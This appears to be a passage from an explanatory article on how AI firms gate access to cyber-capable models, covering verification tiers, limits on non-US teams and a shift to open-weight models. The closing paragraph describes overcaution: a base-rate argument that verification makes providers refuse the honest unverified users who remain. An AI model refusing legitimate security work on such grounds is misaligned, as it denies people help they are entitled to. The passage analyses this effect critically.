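Freelance penetration testers can get only Defense Access from Anthropic, but penetration testing requires Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show a recent report or client reference. Work for clients needs separate approval at every level, so a consultant the hospital hires in an emergency may have to work without her best tool.

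Teams outside the US face additional doubts. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit others. In the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic says it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone will divert the access or compel the applicant to share it. It is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These concerns are reasonable for a tool that can build attacks, but they can put an honest team at a disadvantage because of the country it works in, which it can't control.

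OpenAI presents its approach as the more open one. It wants access to depend on clear, objective criteria and automated identity checks, and writes that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its ordinary verified level comes fairly close to that ideal, but OpenAI itself chose who could use its most permissive models, giving GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted organisations and GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure.

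Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, argues in the InternetUA article that such policies push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models, which they can use without anyone's approval. Hugging Face's switch to GLM 5.2 during its investigation shows that using such a model can work for a team with the skill to run it.

Verification can also make things worse for honest users who are not verified. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask about exploits is an attacker, and half of the honest users become verified and move to a separate service. The share of attackers among the remaining users then doubles to about one in 5,000. A company that follows the rule for blocking has more reason to refuse the honest users who remain, although their behaviour has not changed. It also faces fewer complaints, because its largest customers are no longer affected.
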